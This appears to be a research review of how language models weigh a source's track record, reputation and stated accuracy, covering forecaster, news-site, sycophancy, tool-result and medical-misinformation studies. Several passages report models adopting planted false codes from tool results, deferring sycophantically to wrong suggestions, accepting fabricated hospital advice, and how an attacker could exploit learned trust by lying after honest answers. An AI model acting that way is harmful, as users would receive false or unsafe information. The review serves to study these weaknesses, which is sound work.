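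A low starting point can explain only part of the gap. A forecaster who is right 86% of the time on yes-or-no questions is about 6.3 times as likely to assert a true claim as a false one. If the same ratio held for claims about spirits, then by Bayes' rule an endorsement from this forecaster would raise a 5% belief to 25%, while one from the coin-tossing forecaster would leave it at 5%. Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-5 should then have shown contrasts of 16 to 20 points, and DeepSeek about 25, but all four fell far short. Qwen and Llama started so close to zero that even extending the record fully would have added less than 2 points.

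Guan tested the same explanation by changing the models' starting beliefs. In a new instruction, Guan told each model that it had lived in Harrow all its life and that everyone there knew the river, the mill and the burial ground to have spirits. Spiritual explanations that nobody endorsed now started between 26 and 63. Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-5 still gave the stronger forecaster only 5 to 9 points more on spiritual causes, against 25 or 26 on natural ones. DeepSeek showed a smaller gap, with 4.8 points against 13.1. Qwen's gap disappeared, with 18.4 points on spiritual causes and 14.8 on natural ones. The low starting point therefore probably explains Qwen's original result but not those of Haiku, Sonnet, GPT-5 or DeepSeek. Llama didn't use the record for either kind of cause, so its results can't help explain the gap.

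This check is limited because the instruction changed both the facts of the village and the character the model was playing, so a model may have been imitating a believer instead of reasoning about a world with spirits in it. Each prompt also received only one response.

In this version, Sonnet seems to have extended the stronger forecaster's record to claims about spirits when his method made the record relevant to them. Its contrast on spiritual causes rose to 20.8 points when he said his predictions came from the river spirit, but was 2.0 when he said he read a marked post in the water. Without an endorsement, Sonnet rated the explanations at about 43 in both cases.

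Guan's other two studies suggest that models separate spiritual matters from other subjects more sharply than people do. In one, models and people rated profound-sounding but meaningless statements. People found the statements more credible from a scientist than from a spiritual leader. Most of the models found them more credible from the spiritual leader, except when the same sentences used words from physics. In the other study, a trusted expert said that the mechanism behind a belief was a mystery. People lost confidence in both religious and scientific beliefs, but models answering as those people lost confidence almost only in the scientific ones. The gap between spirits and foxes may therefore be due in large part to how models handle religion. It is weak evidence that models would distinguish, for example, between a surgeon's knowledge of an operation and the surgeon's knowledge of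 what a patient took at home.

### Eight stories and six older models

Five models showed a gap between natural and spiritual causes in most of the eight pairs. Haiku, Sonnet and DeepSeek showed a larger contrast for the natural explanation in all eight, and GPT-5 and Qwen did so in six. Removing any one pair left an average gap of at least 13.6 points for these models, so the result does not depend on a single example. Still, eight stories about one invented village cover few of the things a source can be right or wrong about.

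The models are also a limitation. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning effort, and DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama ran with their reasoning modes off, although all could think briefly before answering. Newer systems may weigh records better. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models 324 scenarios, each with three stages at which the model had to rely on, check or help an imperfect partner. Each scenario included the probabilities and costs, so the best action could be calculated exactly. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the best action at all three stages in 97% of the scenarios. Claude Haiku 4.5, the only one of the seven models also in the Harrow study, did so in 58%.

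Some of these scenarios directly test the limits of a track record. In one, a partner does two kinds of job, and its results on one kind carry no information about the other. The prompt explains how the partner's performance works, so the model only has to reason correctly from a limit it has been given, whereas in Harrow it had to work out the limit itself. Sol's success is therefore good evidence that newer models can respect the limits of a record, but much weaker evidence about where they would place those limits when reading an ordinary document.

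### When the good forecaster credits a spirit

The Harrow study also measured the opposite effect, in which a doubtful statement by a reliable source lowers belief in the source's other claims. In the main version, where the model did not play a villager, the stronger forecaster sometimes said that he learned about the river from its spirit. Compared with the version in which he read a marked post, this reduced the contrast on natural causes in all six models, by about 5 to 18 points. DeepSeek's contrast fell from 23.2 to 5.2. GPT-5's fell from 11.5 to −4.7, so it believed the coin-tossing forecaster slightly more than the one who had been right 18 times.

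The forecaster was equally accurate in both versions. The models may have marked him down for believing in a river spirit because the belief makes him look unreliable about everything else, or because they distrust any method nobody can check. Guan also tested a third version, in which the forecaster had an intuitive sense of the river. Haiku and Qwen marked him down for this at least as much as for the spirit. GPT-5 and DeepSeek marked him down more for the spirit, so the spiritual content seems to matter too for them.

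Even when the forecaster used a respectable method, reading a marked post, the contrast on natural causes was 5 to 9 points lower in Haiku, GPT-5, DeepSeek and Llama than when he did not explain his method. This is a sensible response, because reading a post shows that he can measure water but not that he knows anything about hens. In Qwen, the contrast rose instead, from 18.2 to 26.0.

### Children and the two directions of trust

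A large *D* could mean that the stronger forecaster gained credibility, that the weaker one lost it, or both, but only a gain is credibility transfer. The difference matters because people seem to lose trust more readily than they gain it. Adults in Collins and colleagues' experiment rated a nurse lower after one odd recommendation but barely higher after a sensible one. Psychologists have studied the same question in young children, who must learn most of what they know from others.

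Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004), in *Trust in Testimony*, showed three- and four-year-olds one adult who named familiar objects correctly and another who named them incorrectly. Both adults then named objects the children had never seen. Children who could say which adult had been reliable tended to accept that adult's new names. As in Harrow, the children could not check the new claims, and the only difference between the adults that mattered was their record.

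Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007), in *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, varied how many mistakes two adults made when naming objects. When one adult named all four objects correctly and the other named none, three-year-olds accepted the better adult's new names 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the better adult made one mistake and the other still named none correctly, three-year-olds accepted her names only 50% of the time, apparently trusting her no more than the adult who was always wrong. Four-year-olds still preferred the better adult 80% of the time. In a second experiment, they also preferred her when she named three of the four objects correctly and the other adult named one, so they seem to track how often each adult is wrong.

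These experiments have the same problem as *D*, because children who prefer the accurate adult may just be avoiding the one who calls a brush a plate. *Characterizing Children's Expectations About Expertise and Incompetence* (Koenig and Jaswal, 2011) separated the two possibilities by comparing each kind of adult with someone who made no errors. The first group of children met a dog expert and an adult who knew less about dogs. They preferred the expert's names for new dogs on 64% of trials, but her names for unfamiliar man-made objects on only 44%, which does not differ reliably from guessing. A second group met a woman who called dogs cats and an adult who said only that the dogs were nice. They preferred the neutral adult on 65% of trials about dogs and 67% about objects, so their distrust of the inaccurate woman extended beyond dogs.

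Koenig and Jaswal connect this asymmetry with a general tendency to give bad information more weight than good. But it could be good reasoning, because the two kinds of evidence were not equally strong. Someone who calls a dog a cat four times may have trouble with words in general, and so with the names of other objects. Knowing a Basenji from an Akita is not evidence about those other names. Each figure also rests on only 12 to 14 children. In earlier research, some four-year-olds did extend expertise to another subject, thinking that a chemistry expert would know about the bones of birds.

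Five of the six models extended a track record further than these children did. They treated success at forecasting the river as a reason to trust a forecaster about goats and hens, whereas the children did not treat expertise about dogs as a reason to trust an adult about anything else. The comparison is loose, because the weaker forecaster in Harrow was wrong half the time and the less knowledgeable adult in the dog experiment was never wrong. Adding a villager with no forecasting record who endorsed the same explanations would show whether the models trusted the better forecaster more because of the successes or the weaker one less because of the errors.

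### After one mistake

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) tests another way distrust might spread, through a teammate's errors. Language models play an escape game in teams of four, where three players are copies of the model under test and a script controls when the fourth is right. Each player solves one puzzle, and the team escapes when someone submits all four answers correctly. Checking another player's puzzle costs a coin, but submitting a wrong answer kills the player who submits it, and if nobody submits anything, a random player dies. Chen measures trust by how many fewer checks a model makes per game than it does when it remembers nothing from earlier games.

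With a fourth player who was always right, GPT-5.1 cut its checks from 2.8 per game to 0.4, and Claude Opus 4.6 from 4.9 to 1.3. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, kept checking nearly six times a game. Chen then made the fourth player fail in the first game and answer correctly in the next ten. The results ranged from no effect to a complete loss of trust. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 2.2 checks per game, the same as with a perfect teammate. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 2.8, about as many as with no memory and over four times as many as with a perfect teammate.

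The models also differed in whom they checked. GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at the player who had failed, up from 7%. The two Claude models aimed about a quarter of their checks at that player, as they had before, which Chen interprets as checking the whole team again. That interpretation fits Opus better than Sonnet, because only Opus made more checks than it had with a perfect teammate. Checking everyone also doesn't necessarily mean that a model distrusts the other players because one failed. It may be unsure whom to blame, since players never see who was wrong and have to work it out from conflicting answers or a teammate's death.

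The timing of errors mattered as well as their number. After errors in the first two games, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the player who had failed. After errors in the first and fifth games, it aimed only 24% at that player, although the last error was more recent. Chen suggests that the models carry a short summary between games, which records "D is unreliable" after two failures in a row but not after two scattered ones. The exact percentages are uncertain because each condition had only five or ten runs.

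A mistake can lower trust in the claims around it only if it is noticed, and noticing it is the harder part for both models and people. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read explanations from a language model, some of which contained flawed reasoning. Those who noticed the flaw gave the model an average trust rating of 1.99, while those who missed it gave 3.12, close to the 3.23 for explanations without errors. People who noticed flaws may have been more sceptical to begin with, which could explain some of the difference.

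Neither experiment puts a visible error into a document and then measures belief in the document's other statements. The escape game comes closest, but it measures how often a model pays to check, which depends on the price of checking and the consequences of being wrong as well as on belief. GPT-5.1 might assign a high probability to a teammate's next answer being right and still spend a coin to check it, because a wrong password is fatal.

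### Training models to use a record

The Harrow log printed every forecast beside its outcome, so the track record was easy to see. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, studied a harder case, in which a model is given a new question, answers from other models, called peers, and a history of how those peers answered five earlier questions. As the paper defines it, this history does not mark which earlier answers were right, so the model has to judge them itself, as it would with the discharge note.

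Zhou and colleagues first trained small models with the usual reward for correct final answers. One peer was always right and the other always wrong. To test whether the models had learned to use this history, the researchers swapped the peers' roles on the final question. A model that relied on the record would then have followed the previously reliable peer into error. But when the peers' reasoning was visible, Qwen 2.5-3B mostly judged the answers in front of it. Its accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 81.1% on mathematics problems and rose slightly on programming problems.

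The same model still depended heavily on its peers, though hardly at all on their track records. When both peers were wrong and gave only their final answers, it got 5.4% of the mathematics problems right.

Their remedy splits the task into two stages. In the first, the model sees only the history and writes a short profile of each peer's reliability. In the second, it sees the profile, the new question and the new answers, but not the history. Training rewards the first stage for naming the reliable peer and the second for a correct answer. On the mathematics problems without displayed reasoning, accuracy rose from 73.0% to 81.1%. When a model instead saw everything at once and received both rewards, its accuracy fell to 62.2%, because it learned to guess the reliable peer from the current answers rather than the history.

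The method also helped larger models that followed the two stages without extra training. In the hardest version, one peer always gave the correct answer and three gave wrong answers with subtly flawed reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro answered 36 of 40 difficult science questions correctly without the history, and all 40 with the two stages.

When Zhou and colleagues swapped the peers' roles again, the models using this method did follow the record. Gemini 3 Flash's performance dropped by more than 40% because it relied on a peer that had been right before but was now wrong. This is much stronger evidence of credibility transfer than ordinary training produced. However, Zhou and colleagues warn that models trained to track reliability may rely too much on a peer that later fails or that an attacker takes over. In the version with deceptive peers, the peer with the good record is always right during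 training, so the models get no practice with cases where a good record is misleading. A strategic source could exploit this by answering five questions honestly and lying on the sixth.

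## Whether models give weight to who is speaking

Guan's forecasters came with a record of earlier answers, but most documents come only with a name, such as a hospital's or a newspaper's. The hospital's reputation can explain why a model accepts the blood-thinner statement only if models consider how reliable a named source is. The simplest test keeps a claim fixed, changes who makes it, and measures whether the model's belief changes. The source usually makes only one claim in these experiments, so a change in belief shows trust in a name or description rather than credibility transfer.

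### Real news sites and distorted numbers

Ashkinaze and colleagues ran this test with real news sites, in a benchmark called Learn2Discern. They tested 13 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, in nearly 670,000 trials. Every question has a numeric answer, such as the percentage of Americans who viewed God as a judge in 1973. The prompt attributes a figure to one of 132 news sites, and that figure is the true value multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. The sites' reliability scores combine several existing ratings. The researchers chose equal numbers of sites at each combination of popularity and reliability to separate the effects of the two.

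They define two main measures. The size of the update is Δ = |*P*₁ − *P*₂|, where *P*₁ is the model's answer before it sees the claim and *P*₂ is its answer afterwards. *Source discernment* is ρ(Δ, *S*), the rank correlation between the update size and the site's reliability score *S*. It runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means the model tends to update more for more reliable sites.

*Truth discernment* measures whether the model moves further when the claim would bring it closer to the truth. If *T* is the true value and *C* the claimed one, accepting the claim would improve the answer by *I* = |*P*₁ − *T*| − |*C* − *T*|, and truth discernment is ρ(Δ, *I*). Suppose the true value is 60 and a site gives the value as 120. A model that first answered 200 would cut its error from 140 to 60 by accepting the claim, so *I* is 80. A model that first answered 50 would raise its error from 10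 to 60, so *I* is −50.

Source discernment was close to zero in every model, ranging from 0.019 for Qwen2.5-14B to 0.06 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, with GPT-5 at 0.032. Across all the models, updates correlated more strongly with a source's popularity (0.07) than with its reliability (0.03), but popularity still explained only half a percent of the variation in the ranked updates.

Larger and newer models had better truth discernment but no better source discernment. GPT-5 had the highest truth discernment score, at 0.22, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the lowest, at −0.25. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that general reasoning helps a model judge whether a number is plausible, whereas judging a news site takes specific knowledge that training may not supply.

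The measure could explain part of the weakness. The questions range from percentages to national economic statistics, so the size of an update depends heavily on the question, regardless of the source. Ashkinaze and colleagues also compared pairs of trials with the same question and the same distortion. The more reliable site produced the larger update in 51% or 52% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. However, they counted each tie as half, so a model that always adopted the site's figure, or never did, would also score 50%.

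The sites' reliability may also have mattered little for these questions. A site with poor political coverage can still report a school statistic correctly, and Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that a source's credibility can depend on the claim. Or the models may have treated the prompt as hearsay, since a user was telling them what a site had said. But presenting the claim as a retrieved snippet made no difference for GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini, the two models tested this way.

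### Misjudging a source, and not using the judgment

A model can fail this test because it misjudges which sites are reliable, or because it judges them correctly but doesn't use the judgment. To tell these apart, Ashkinaze and colleagues used a prompt that asked the model to rate the site's reliability from 0 to 1 before answering again. The models were moderately good at this, with a correlation of 0.41 between their ratings and the real scores. Under this prompt, updates had a correlation of 0.089 with real reliability and 0.46 with the models' own ratings. Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that both failures occur, since 0.41 and 0.46 are both well below 1.

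The 0.46 correlation probably overstates how much the models relied on their opinion of the site. The prompt told them to update significantly for reliable sources and minimally for unreliable ones, so the figure partly measures whether they followed that instruction. They also rated the site after seeing the claimed number. A model that found the number absurd might have rated the site lower and kept its own answer for that reason, which would produce a correlation even if its opinion of the site had no effect on its answer.

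Another prompt, which described the task as Bayesian updating, also improved source discernment but made models give up correct answers more often. Asking the model to check its original answer first helped it keep correct answers, and step-by-step reasoning improved some of the truth measures. Asking these models to consider the source has some effect, which suggests that they often don't do so unprompted.

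### Telling the model how reliable the source is

A prompt can state a source's accuracy, so the model doesn't have to recall it. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* used such prompts with three models from 2026 and the older Qwen3-32B, all with extended reasoning off. It counts only questions that the model had answered correctly without a suggestion. As the stated accuracy rose from 20% to 90%, Gemma 4 31B followed the source's wrong answers far more often and Claude Sonnet 4.6 somewhat more often, while Qwen3-32B's rate barely changed. GPT-5.4's rate stayed between 7% and 10%.

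Whether a large response is a mistake depends on how sure the model was to begin with. Suppose a reader gives its own answer probability *c* and spreads the rest evenly over the other options. Suppose also that the source is right with probability *r* and otherwise picks a wrong option at random. If the source names a different option, then by Bayes' rule, in a calculation original to this report, the odds of that option against the reader's own answer are

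(1 − *c*)/*c* × *r*/(1 − *r*).

These odds exceed 1 exactly when *r* is greater than *c*. A reader who is 70% sure should therefore keep its answer when the source is right half the time, and give it up when the source is right 90% of the time.

By this standard, Gemma's sharp rise looks sensible, and GPT-5.4's flat response is harder to justify. GPT-5.4 got only 46% of the questions right without a suggestion, so some of its correct answers were probably guesses. Yet it abandoned fewer than 10% of its correct answers when a source described as 90% accurate disagreed. It may not have believed the description. Qwen3-32B had a different problem, because it followed the source about a quarter of the time no matter how accurate the prompt said it was.

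The calculation assumes that wrong answers are random, but models and their sources often make the same mistakes. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that a suggested answer is more persuasive when the model already gives it some support. A model is therefore easily persuaded when a source repeats an error the model already tends to make. Kawada and Kellis also found that the same evidence can help on problems a model struggles with and hurt on problems it can already solve. How far a model should follow a source therefore depends on more than the source's reliability.

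Describing a source in words had more effect than giving its accuracy as a number. All four models in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* followed "a subject expert" more often than a source described as right 90% of the time. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 17.0% and 9.6%. Overall, the models followed wrong answers 41.1% of the time when they were attributed to the expert and 12.5% when they were described as most people's choice. If the same is true of documents, models could give more weight to a hospital's letterhead than to a figure for the accuracy of its notes.

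### When the source is always wrong

Some of a model's shift towards a source's answer has nothing to do with the source. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* measured this in two very small models from 2026, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B. The models answered each question hundreds of times so that the researchers could estimate how a suggestion changed the log-odds of an answer, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that the model gives that answer. On a four-option question, a source that is right with probability *r* should shift the log-odds of its suggestion by log(3*r*/(1 − *r*)). This is zero when *r* is 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, and negative when *r* is lower.

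| Stated accuracy | Shift by Bayes' rule | Gemma 4 E2B | Qwen 3.5 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | 1.72 | 2.00 |
| 5% | −1.85 | 1.52 | 2.53 |
| 25% | 0 | 1.59 | 2.70 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 1.61 | 2.89 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 1.68 | 3.30 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 1.91 | 3.99 |

Gemma chose an option 49% of the time when no source suggested it, 73% when a source that was always wrong suggested it, and 75% when a source that was 95% accurate did. The presence of a suggestion therefore affected Gemma far more than the source's accuracy. Qwen responded more to accuracy, but its log-odds for the suggested option rose by only 1.46 as the source's accuracy increased from 5% to 95%, compared with 5.89 under Bayes' rule.

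Both models moved away from an option when the prompt said that a professor thought it was wrong. The option's log-odds fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. Yet a suggestion from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised the suggested option's log-odds by about 0.44 in both. A warning that a retrieved excerpt was untrusted weakened the excerpt's effect but did not remove it.

Training might give a model the habit of following sources whether or not they are informative. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave a tiny network the same reward for following hints from an informative source and from a useless one, and it learned to follow both. They could not check whether Qwen's or Gemma's training had done the same. A model with this habit would repeat the blood-thinner statement regardless of how much it trusted the hospital.

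### Stated accuracy in newer models

Much larger models from 2026 do respond to a source's stated accuracy. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and added a source that endorsed a plausible wrong option. The models adopted the wrong option more often when the source's stated accuracy was higher. When the user and a more credible source endorsed different wrong options, a model that changed its answer usually switched to the source's option.

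The models differed greatly in how readily they adopted suggestions, whoever made them. In a comparison where half of the suggestions were correct, Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of the user's suggestions and 98% of those from a trustworthy source, such as an expert or a textbook. Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and 27% of the trustworthy source's. Opus 5 therefore resisted good advice from better sources as well as false suggestions from users. Instructions that made a model defer less to users also tended to make it defer less to trustworthy sources.

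A model's trust in a source should also affect how firmly it holds the source's claim once other evidence arrives. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave open-weight models a source's report of how likely a coin was to land heads, and described the source's earlier reports as accurate 95% or 55% of the time. They then showed the models new tosses. An ideal reasoner would discount the weaker source's report from the start and drop it once the tosses contradicted it. Of six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, only Qwen3-32B did both. That model had ignored stated accuracy on multiple-choice questions, so a model's use of source reliability in one task may not predict its use in another.

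### When two sources disagree

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found that models consistently prefer some sources over others when two sources conflict. Across 13 models, the overall ranking was governments first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. The models also preferred popular sources to less popular ones, in line with the popularity effect in Learn2Discern.

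Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested separately whether models recognise the better source and whether they use that knowledge. In their scenarios, two observers report conflicting states of affairs, and the prompt includes how often each observer's earlier reports were correct. The researchers then swap the two track records and leave everything else unchanged. They measure the effect as the percentage-point change in how often the model chooses the state the second observer reported. In a separate request, they ask the model which observer has the better track record.

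| Model | Identifies the better source (%) | Effect of swapping histories (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0 | 88.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 |

These eight of the study's 13 models could almost always name the better source, but the effect of source quality on their choices ranged from none to a complete reversal. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 responded more to whether reports rested on independent evidence, with effects of 70 and 55 points. Qwen3.8-27B responded to when the reported events happened, with an effect of 44 points.

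However, choices are a coarse measure of trust. GPT-6 Sol would score 100 even if it only slightly preferred the better source, as long as nothing else separated the two. A model that scores 0 might have become less confident without changing its choice.

Learn2Discern found no improvement in source discernment up to GPT-5, but the difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol suggests that some later models use source reliability much more. The two results can't be compared directly because the tasks are too different, since Learn2Discern relied on models to recall each site's reputation. Newer models also don't always improve, as Qwen3.8-27B responded less than the older Qwen3.6-27B.

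Prompting helped here too. Restating the facts made two of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen models more sensitive to the histories. When Zhang and colleagues added a principle for weighing the evidence to a structured record of it, the effect of the swap grew by 39 and 47 points. The added text contained no new evidence, so these models could already use the histories.

### When only the bad source has an answer

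No other statement competes with the one about the blood thinner, because the model's input contains nothing else about what the patient took. *The SMeL Test* shows how much the lack of a competing statement matters. It tests GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and three models from 2025 (o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Its documents describe invented agencies, crimes and disasters, so the models have no prior knowledge of them. The documents imitate sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction, the anonymous forum 4chan and rambling texts with no author.

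In the task where only an unreliable document answers the question and the model should abstain, GPT-4o and o3 gave the unreliable answer more than 99% of the time, o4-mini at least 95% and Llama at least 90%. Gemini gave it for 37% of questions when the source was 4chan, 47% when it was an unattributed text and 71% when it was fan fiction.

In another task, a reliable document and an unreliable one give different answers to the same question. When Britannica contradicted fan fiction, o3's error rate fell to 2.8% and GPT-4o's to 24.3%. The models could also say which sources were more trustworthy when asked. But they mainly used source reliability to choose between answers, and rarely to reject the only answer available.

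In a third task, the model must write a factual summary based on a reliable document and an unreliable one, each containing a fact that the other lacks. Fan fiction, 4chan or unattributed texts influenced 41% to 56% of o3's summaries, even though o3 had done so well at resolving contradictions. This task most resembles summarising the discharge note, because nothing contradicts the doubtful fact. In one failure, Gemini's reasoning began with a statement that fan fiction is not a factual source, but its final summary still named a grant programme that only the fan fiction mentioned.

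The test can also make models look worse than they are. One version added contradictory details about someone's clothing to real news articles. When asked about Colin Powell's shirt, Gemini rated Reuters as more trustworthy than the unknown source but still answered that it didn't know. Most of its errors in this version were refusals like this one, rather than cases where it accepted the less trustworthy source's claim.

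### Answers that come back from a tool

If a discharge note reaches the model as the output of a tool that searches hospital records, the model might trust it for that reason. Shapira and colleagues found that a false answer was especially persuasive when a lookup tool returned it. But for most of their models, it was nearly as persuasive when a user only said that the tool had returned it, so being described as a lookup result seems to matter more than actually arriving through the tool.

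Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, tested whether the channel a claim arrives through affects whether Claude Opus 5 repeats it. The model had to give the colour code assigned to an item or abstain. The conversation never showed the correct code, but it could contain a false one planted in a record or statement. In August 2026, Claude gave the false code in 14 of 24 trials when it appeared in a tool result, and in none of 22 usable trials when it appeared in an earlier assistant message. A repeat four days later found 7 of 24 and 0 of 24.

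In a third experiment, Claude followed plain text about as often as a tool result. Bronder told the model in advance to inspect two records, a tool result and a piece of plain text, and put both in the user's final message. Only one of them concerned the item in question. Claude gave the false code in 57 of 60 trials when it came from the tool and in all 60 when it came from plain text. The earlier results, which suggested that tool results have special authority, may instead have arisen because the task asked for a record and the tool result supplied one, while the assistant's message was an unsupported remark. Claude may also have followed the records only because the task offered no other basis for an answer.

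Bronder also tried labelling the tool result as unchecked. Claude gave the false code in 15 of 24 trials with the label and 14 of 24 without it. When the planted code was correct, Claude gave it in only 3 of 12 trials with the label, against 11 of 12 without. Claude had no way to tell correct codes from false ones, so it makes sense to combine the trials. Overall, it gave the planted code in 18 of 36 trials with the label and 25 of 36 without. The label may have made Claude more cautious, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

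In a separate run, Bronder gave Claude a tool that could check the code independently. Claude used it in all 144 conversations and gave the correct answer every time. Claude could use the tool without penalty, and the tool was always right. A physician's system may have no pharmacy record to consult, which leaves the model with only the note.

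## One false statement in an otherwise genuine document

Bronder's records contained a false code and little else, so Claude had almost nothing to judge them by. A false statement in a real discharge note sits among many true ones. The largest test of such documents, by Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Mount Sinai hospital system in New York, appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. Models accepted false claims roughly five times as often in hospital notes as in social media posts. Credibility transfer could produce that gap, but so could several other differences between a note and a post.

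### Cold milk in a hospital note

The researchers took real discharge notes from a database of hospital records, and two physicians added one fabricated recommendation to each. According to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, an account of the study, physicians also picked 140 false claims from more than 760 posts on two public forums. A third set contained short clinical scenarios that physicians had checked for realism. In a neutral prompt, the researchers asked the model to identify medically incorrect or fabricated information. In ten more prompts, they presented the same case with a named fallacy, such as an appeal to authority or to popularity.

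With the neutral prompt, models accepted the false claim in about 32% of cases overall (Reuters, *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate*, 2026). The rate was 46.1% for discharge notes and 8.9% for Reddit posts (Dennstädt, *Medical False Statements*).

Accounts of the study differ on its size. Mount Sinai's press release, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, and Reuters both give more than a million prompts, but the press release gives nine models and Reuters gives 20. The correct figures are almost certainly 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, which appear in the journal's commentary, reprinted in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, and in HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*. "More than a million" is consistent with 3.4 million, but none of these accounts explains the figure of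 nine models.

In one example, a note told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to "drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms". Several models treated this as ordinary medical guidance instead of flagging it as unsafe. They might have accepted it because cold milk is a familiar home remedy that sounds harmless, because the sentence was in the section where doctors put their advice and matched the style of the advice around it, or because the rest of the note was genuine. The study recorded only whether a model accepted the sentence, so it can't show which of these features mattered.

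Unlike the blood-thinner statement, the milk advice may be something a model can judge from what it learned about medicine in training. If the model accepts the advice, that is therefore only weak evidence of how far it would rely on a hospital for a claim it can't verify.

Models varied greatly in how often they accepted the false claims. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% overall, the lowest rate of any model that gave usable answers, while the worst model accepted 63.6%. A medical model called MediPhi accepted 0%, but only because it refused almost every request. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% on average, and those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. The models named in these accounts, such as GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemma 3, date from 2024 and 2025, so current systems may do much better.

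### Why the notes and the posts are hard to compare

The notes and the posts tested different claims, although Dennstädt writes that the notes contained "the same or similar false information" as the posts. Physicians made up the recommendations for the notes and collected the forum claims from real posts. Besides cold milk, the notes advised patients to avoid citrus before laboratory tests and to dissolve a laxative in hot water to activate its ingredients. The posts included claims about putting garlic in the rectum and about foods that work as well as prescription blood thinners. A model could find the forum claims much less plausible without considering the source of either set.

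A calculation made for this report shows how much this could matter. Suppose a reader trusts notes and posts equally, and doubles the odds of any claim that appears in either. A claim that started at 30% rises to 46%, and one that started at 5% rises to just under 10%. These numbers nearly match the two acceptance rates, even though the reader trusts the hospital's notes no more than the posts. An acceptance rate across many claims is not a degree of belief in one, but a difference in plausibility would affect both in the same direction.

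Notes and posts also differ in genre, authority and probably length. Length matters because the prompt asked models to find false content. A model that fails to flag one false line in a long note may have overlooked it, but the claim is harder to overlook in a forum post that may contain little else.

The models also could not confirm most of the details around the false advice, because they had no records against which to check a real patient's age or blood results. Any trust in those details would have come from the type of document rather than from the source's track record.

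Acceptance was low for the physician-checked scenarios, even though they were clinical in style, like the notes. Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, said that the way a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct, but that does not fully explain the result. If clinical wording were enough, the models should have accepted the scenarios about as often as the notes. Something else about the notes must have contributed, perhaps their length, the mildness of the false advice or the genuine material around it.

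The fallacy prompts are better evidence about source trust because they changed the wording around a claim but not the document. Models accepted false advice in notes more often when the prompt added that a senior clinician had confirmed the statement than when the prompt was neutral. The endorsement made no material difference for forum claims, possibly because they were too implausible for any endorsement to make them believable.

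A warning that ignoring the statement could have serious medical consequences also raised acceptance in notes, although it named no authority. Most of the other fallacies lowered acceptance or left it about the same. The appeal to popularity reduced it to about one case in eight overall. The models may have treated an obviously weak argument in the prompt as a sign that the claim was unreliable.

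### An invented term in an invented patient

An earlier study by many of the same researchers, published in *Communications Medicine* in 2025, used fictional patient scenarios. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation*, each contained one made-up disease, symptom or test. Models reviewed each scenario first without guidance and then with a one-line caution that the information might be inaccurate.

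HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* names two of the invented details, a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". Without the caution, six models elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of cases. Medical Economics (2025) reports the highest rate as 83%. The caution cut these errors nearly in half.

The patients were fictional, so the details around the invented term were plausible but not true of anyone. A model could have checked whether the symptoms fitted the diagnosis, but it had no confirmed facts about the patient to show that the author was reliable. Models can therefore accept an invented term at a high rate even when the author has no record of true statements about the case.

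The caution removed almost half of the errors, even though it left the scenario unchanged and gave no hint about which detail was false. Some models had apparently been going along with the scenario's premises, as a student does with an exam question. Instructions may also explain why models accepted few false claims in the scenarios of the 2026 study, where even the neutral prompt asked them to look for false content. But the two studies used different claims and different sets of models, so the instructions may not account for the whole difference.

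### Two versions of the same guideline

In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 hospital cases and gave 21 models two clinical guideline excerpts for each. One excerpt was authentic, and the other was identical except for a single alteration, such as a wrong dose. When asked to choose the more trustworthy excerpt, the models chose the altered one in 40.6% of 10,500 decisions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

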